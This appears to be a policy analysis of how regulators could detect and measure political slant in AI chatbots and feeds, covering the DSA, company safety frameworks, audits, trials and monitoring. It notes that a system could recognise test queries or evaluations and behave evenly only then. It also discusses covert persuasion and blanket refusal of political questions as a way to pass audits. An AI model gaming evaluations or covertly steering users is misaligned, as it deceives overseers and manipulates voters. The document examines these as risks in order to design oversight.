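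It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA's obligations will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chatbot often answers without searching the web. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess those answers too, as part of a "related system", but the Commission has not settled the question.

Designated companies must assess the risks of their services at least once a year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment includes "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The law requires neither intent nor proven harm, so it covers a small cumulative nudge. Such a nudge is harder to find, because the companies assess themselves. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the civil society groups Liberties and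 EPD, reviews the reports that Meta, Google, TikTok, X and LinkedIn published in November 2025. It found no baselines, no measures of how varied users' exposure was, and no comparison with what would have happened without the safeguards. The companies mostly blamed bad actors rather than their own ranking systems. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* is similarly sober about recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland.

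The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) encourages companies to evaluate their election safeguards with A/B tests, which randomly show users different versions of a feature, and to give outsiders free access to data on election risks. But the Commission does not say how large an effect would require action.

The DSA also gives researchers a legal route to company data. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and that others, including non-profit groups, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch is already using the first route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Publicly accessible data will reveal little about a chatbot because most conversations are private. Neither route lets researchers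 randomly assign users to different versions of a system.

Companies have set some thresholds themselves. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines capability levels that call for extra safeguards, and Google DeepMind (2025) added one for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. The framework's April 2026 version lists this threshold under misuse, which doesn't fit well with a slant that the company introduced itself or never noticed. A shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation would also hardly count as substantial.

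Google DeepMind (2026) describes randomised experiments that compare people's attitudes before and after a model steers them, explicitly or less explicitly, with those of a group that has no AI. The company studies both whether the model changes minds (efficacy) and how often it tries to manipulate (propensity). It still calls the threshold exploratory. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

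OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, originally tracked persuasion. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Those measures may well stop a customer from running a propaganda campaign, but they are less suited to addressing a slant in the model's ordinary answers.

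### Four things a regulator could measure

| Trigger | Who could measure it | Likely false alarm | Likely miss | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | The company, with an outside check | A popular service that people rarely use for politics | A small service that dominates one country | Split the service or change how it counts users |
| Audited slant | Anyone who can query the system | Accurate answers that happen to favour one side | A slant that depends on the user's history | Recognise test queries and answer them evenly |
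| Exposure to slanted material | The company, or a volunteer panel | Material that people see but ignore | Rare topics, and apps the panel cannot record | Withhold logs or move the slant to an unrecorded feature |
| Measured opinion change | The company, or researchers with their own software | Chance results among many trials | Effects too small for the trial, or spillovers between users | Behave better during the trial |

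The number of users is the easiest measurement to check, but it shows only how many people a system could influence. A chatbot used by 4 million of a small country's 5 million voters would have less than a tenth of the users needed for designation under the DSA. A national threshold, such as 10% of a country's voters, would cover such a chatbot. Even then, a user count is better for deciding which companies to examine than for deciding which ones have a problem.

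An audit measures slant directly, for example as the share of answers that favour one side minus the share that favour the other. It can start as soon as a company releases a system, and it exposes no one to manipulation. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors could notice when the same prompts start to produce more political answers. They add that a company pushing a general left-wing or right-wing line would be easier to catch than one promoting a single policy, because the slant would affect many more topics.

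Their experiment also shows how an auditor could miss a slant. The chatbot mentioned universal basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. An auditor who replayed 50 randomly chosen conversations like these would have an 18% chance of seeing no mention (0.966⁵⁰). With 200 conversations, that chance falls to about 0.1%. If the company showed the slant only to undecided voters in one district, a larger sample would not be enough, and auditors would also need realistic accounts with different locations and histories.

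Some AI systems may also recognise when they are being tested. The European Commission's AI Act guidelines give the example of a system that learns when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission considers this a deceptive technique that the Act may prohibit if it is likely to cause significant harm. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by using real questions, with the users' consent, and by mixing political queries with ordinary ones.

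Exposure matters because a mild slant in the answer to a common question may reach millions more people than a strong slant on an obscure one. Companies could calculate exposure from their logs, and panels of volunteers could check it independently. But exposure alone is a poor trigger, because people often see political material without changing their minds.

Measuring opinion change comes closest to the actual concern, but it is slow and expensive, and the companies hold the best data. They can also change a system while researchers are studying it, as Meta did in 2020 with its temporary measures against election misinformation. A regulator would need a record of all major changes made during a trial and the right to repeat the trial without notice.

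### A two-stage rule

These measurements are more useful in sequence. A regulator could limit the rule to systems with a large national audience, run a cheap audit of each system's slant, and require a randomised trial only if the slant exceeds a set level. The trial would compare the beliefs of people using the existing system with those of people using a more balanced version, and the regulator would judge the difference against the smallest effect it considers important.

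The limits in this example are illustrative, not proposed values. Suppose the audit threshold is a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of answers favouring each side. To avoid reacting to chance, the whole 95% interval for the gap must lie above 20. If 65% of 400 independent answers favour one side and 35% the other, the gap is 30 points, with an interval from about 21 to 39, so the system goes to the second stage.

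Suppose the smallest effect of interest, averaged over everyone assigned to the system, is 1 percentage point on an evenly split vote, or 0.02 SD. If 30% of voters use the system, an effect of that size would move 0.3% of all votes and change the margin by 0.6 percentage points. An interval around the estimated effect would trigger oversight if it were entirely above 0.02 SD and end the inquiry if it were entirely below. If the interval included 0.02 SD, the result would be unresolved.

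The table applies this limit and a looser one of 0.10 SD, or 5 percentage points, to published results. The effects are in SD, and the conversion from opinion scales to votes is approximate.

| System | Would the audit flag it? | Effect (95% interval) | Limit of 0.02 SD | Limit of 0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant favouring social media | Yes | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | Above | Unresolved |
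| Chatbot favouring social media, in paid discussions | Yes | 0.168 (0.095 to 0.240) | Above | Unresolved |
| One open conversation about universal basic income | Yes | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) | Above | Above |
| Eight weeks of covert chatbot remarks | Depends on the accounts used | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | Unresolved | Below |
| Chatbots behaving naturally | Unknown | −0.004 (−0.034 to 0.028) | Unresolved | Below |
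| X's feed algorithm, switched on | Probably not | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | Above | Unresolved |

The first three results would not be enough to trigger oversight in practice, because researchers directed people to the slanted material and the main effects were short-term. They show what a system can do once someone uses it this way. A fair second stage would measure the assignment effect in ordinary use, some weeks after the trial began. Only the covert chatbot and X feed studies come close to that, and both reveal problems with the rule.

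Even a trial with 2,566 respondents in the final survey couldn't establish whether the effect of covert remarks exceeds the stricter limit of 0.02 SD. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, researchers would need a standard error of about 0.005, instead of 0.018, to have an 80% chance of the whole confidence interval falling above that limit. That would take about 33,000 respondents, 13 times as many. At the original recruitment rate, researchers would have to invite about 64 million voters. Realistically, the company would have to run the trial on its own users, with outsiders controlling the design and analysis.

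The X feed might never reach the second stage, so the rule could miss a system with one of the largest measured effects in everyday use. Gauthier and colleagues measured increases of 20% for conservative posts and 3% for liberal ones. Those increases would turn an evenly split feed into a mix of 54% to 46%, a gap of only about 8 points.

Lowering the audit threshold to 5 points would help, but auditors would need to classify more than 5,000 posts to be confident that an 8-point gap exceeded it, and many harmless systems would exceed it too. A better safeguard is to send a few randomly chosen systems to a trial even if they pass the audit. The trial results would also show whether the audit threshold predicts any effect on users' opinions. Nobody knows this yet because researchers have rarely measured a real product's slant and its effect on users in the same study.

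The outcome of several cases depends on what is chosen as the smallest effect that matters, and statistics alone cannot settle that choice. A limit of 0.10 SD would close the covert chatbot case. But if 30% of voters used a system, an effect just under that limit could change a referendum's margin by nearly 3 points. The limit is therefore too lenient for elections, though it may be reasonable for opinions about social media.

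A regulator must also decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive trial. Counting it as a pass rewards companies for running small, noisy trials, but counting it as a failure puts every company too small to run a huge trial under oversight. The fairest solution is to require a minimum precision from companies large enough to achieve it, and to keep auditing the rest.

### Monitoring, auditing or waiting

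Epstein wants permanent monitoring instead of occasional tests. He told the Senate subcommittee that search results, suggestions and recommended videos influence people and then disappear without a record. Because companies personalise this content, he argued, monitors must record what real people see, as Nielsen does with television audiences. He described a $3 million system covering more than 13,000 registered voters, or roughly $230 per person, with a public dashboard. He had what he called court-admissible data in 15 states and expected companies to back down if he could collect it in all 50.

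Public bodies have good reason to record exposure, which neither audits nor occasional trials do well. The cost to them is small, and a lasting record would let researchers investigate a slant that nobody suspected at the time. Companies would also find it harder to behave well only during a test.

The best reply is that a permanent record of exposure still doesn't measure influence. It also includes few conversations on rare subjects. If 13,000 people each had ten chatbot conversations a week, the panel would record 130,000 a week. At the rates Anthropic found before the 2026 midterms, about 660 would concern elections or voting, and users would ask whom or what to vote for in only 13. This is enough to detect a broad slant, but not one confined to a local race.

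Collecting chatbot conversations would also reduce privacy, because people tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships. The independence of whoever collects the data matters too, since Epstein collected his while publicly accusing Google of rigging elections, which gave sceptics reason to doubt his ratings even if he made them carefully. A public panel would be more convincing if it published its methods and had teams with opposing political views rate the same pages without knowing which company produced them.

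Supporters of audits alone can reply that most of this intrusion is unnecessary. Auditors don't need to follow real people, can repeat a test whenever a company updates its model, and can publish a finding before an election, while a field trial would still be recruiting participants. But the X result suggests that a mild slant can matter, and the natural chatbot conversations suggest that a lean in survey answers may not. A regulator that punished companies on audit results alone would sometimes penalise a system that changed nobody's mind and ignore one that changed people's minds.

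Others would wait until someone demonstrates an effect in the field. Their best evidence is that the covert chatbot hardly moved opinions. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need more obvious persuasion to have a meaningful effect, and that this would be easier to regulate. Oversight has drawbacks even when it finds nothing, and a government that starts investigating political speech may not stop at harmful cases.

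However, outsiders usually can't run large enough trials, so a policy of waiting for field evidence lets companies decide whether that evidence will ever exist. Velez and colleagues note that a shift as small as the one they found could matter in a close election, and they call for future studies to measure how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use. It makes sense to require data access and audits now and wait before restricting what a system may say, because the access and audits would show whether restrictions are needed.

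### Who decides what is neutral

Whoever picks an audit's baseline can influence its result. Auditors could reduce this influence by using comparisons that don't require them to define a neutral answer. They could ask identical questions about two candidates with the names exchanged, or compare a model's answers before and after an update. Swapping names can reveal unequal treatment, but some differences are justified because candidates have different records. With a before-and-after comparison, auditors don't have to decide which answer was right, but they will miss a slant that was there from the start.

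Where auditors need a baseline, they could publish several in advance and act only if a slant appears relative to most of them. People from different parties could agree on these baselines before anyone knows which side they will help. This would stop officials from changing the standard after seeing the results, though it would not remove the disagreement.

Factual questions are harder to handle. A chatbot that correctly tells everyone that vaccines do not cause autism has the largest possible slant on that question. A regulator could exempt settled facts, but someone would then have to decide which facts are settled, and politicians often dispute them because they matter to voters. An audit result should therefore lead to a closer look at accuracy and effects, not directly to an order to balance the answers.

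Governments may also use oversight to steer content toward their own side. In their letter to Google, the three senators used privately collected data to press the company about political content while officials were still counting votes. Epstein presents the letter as a success for monitoring. Whatever effect it had, a governing party could make the same demand with worse data and threaten the company more severely.

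The EU has a version of this problem because the Commission, a political body, also enforces the DSA. In its election guidelines, the Commission tells companies to protect freedom of expression and show that their moderation does not affect the equality of candidates. These principles are sensible, but a company facing a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover may still try to guess what officials want. Hajdari reports that the Trump administration has also threatened to retaliate against countries whose digital rules target American companies.

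The two-stage rule would be safer if different bodies measured slant, set the thresholds and ordered remedies, and if courts could review each decision. The thresholds should apply equally to a slant in either direction, and the regulator should not change them during a campaign. A company that crossed a threshold would first have to publish the finding and test a more balanced version, but officials could not dictate an answer.

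Even this could push companies to make their chatbots refuse political questions. A chatbot that refused them all would favour neither side and pass the audit, but voters in obscure contests, who have few other sources, would lose useful information. Refusing more questions about one party than about another would be a slant. Auditors should therefore count refusals separately for each side, along with the answers.
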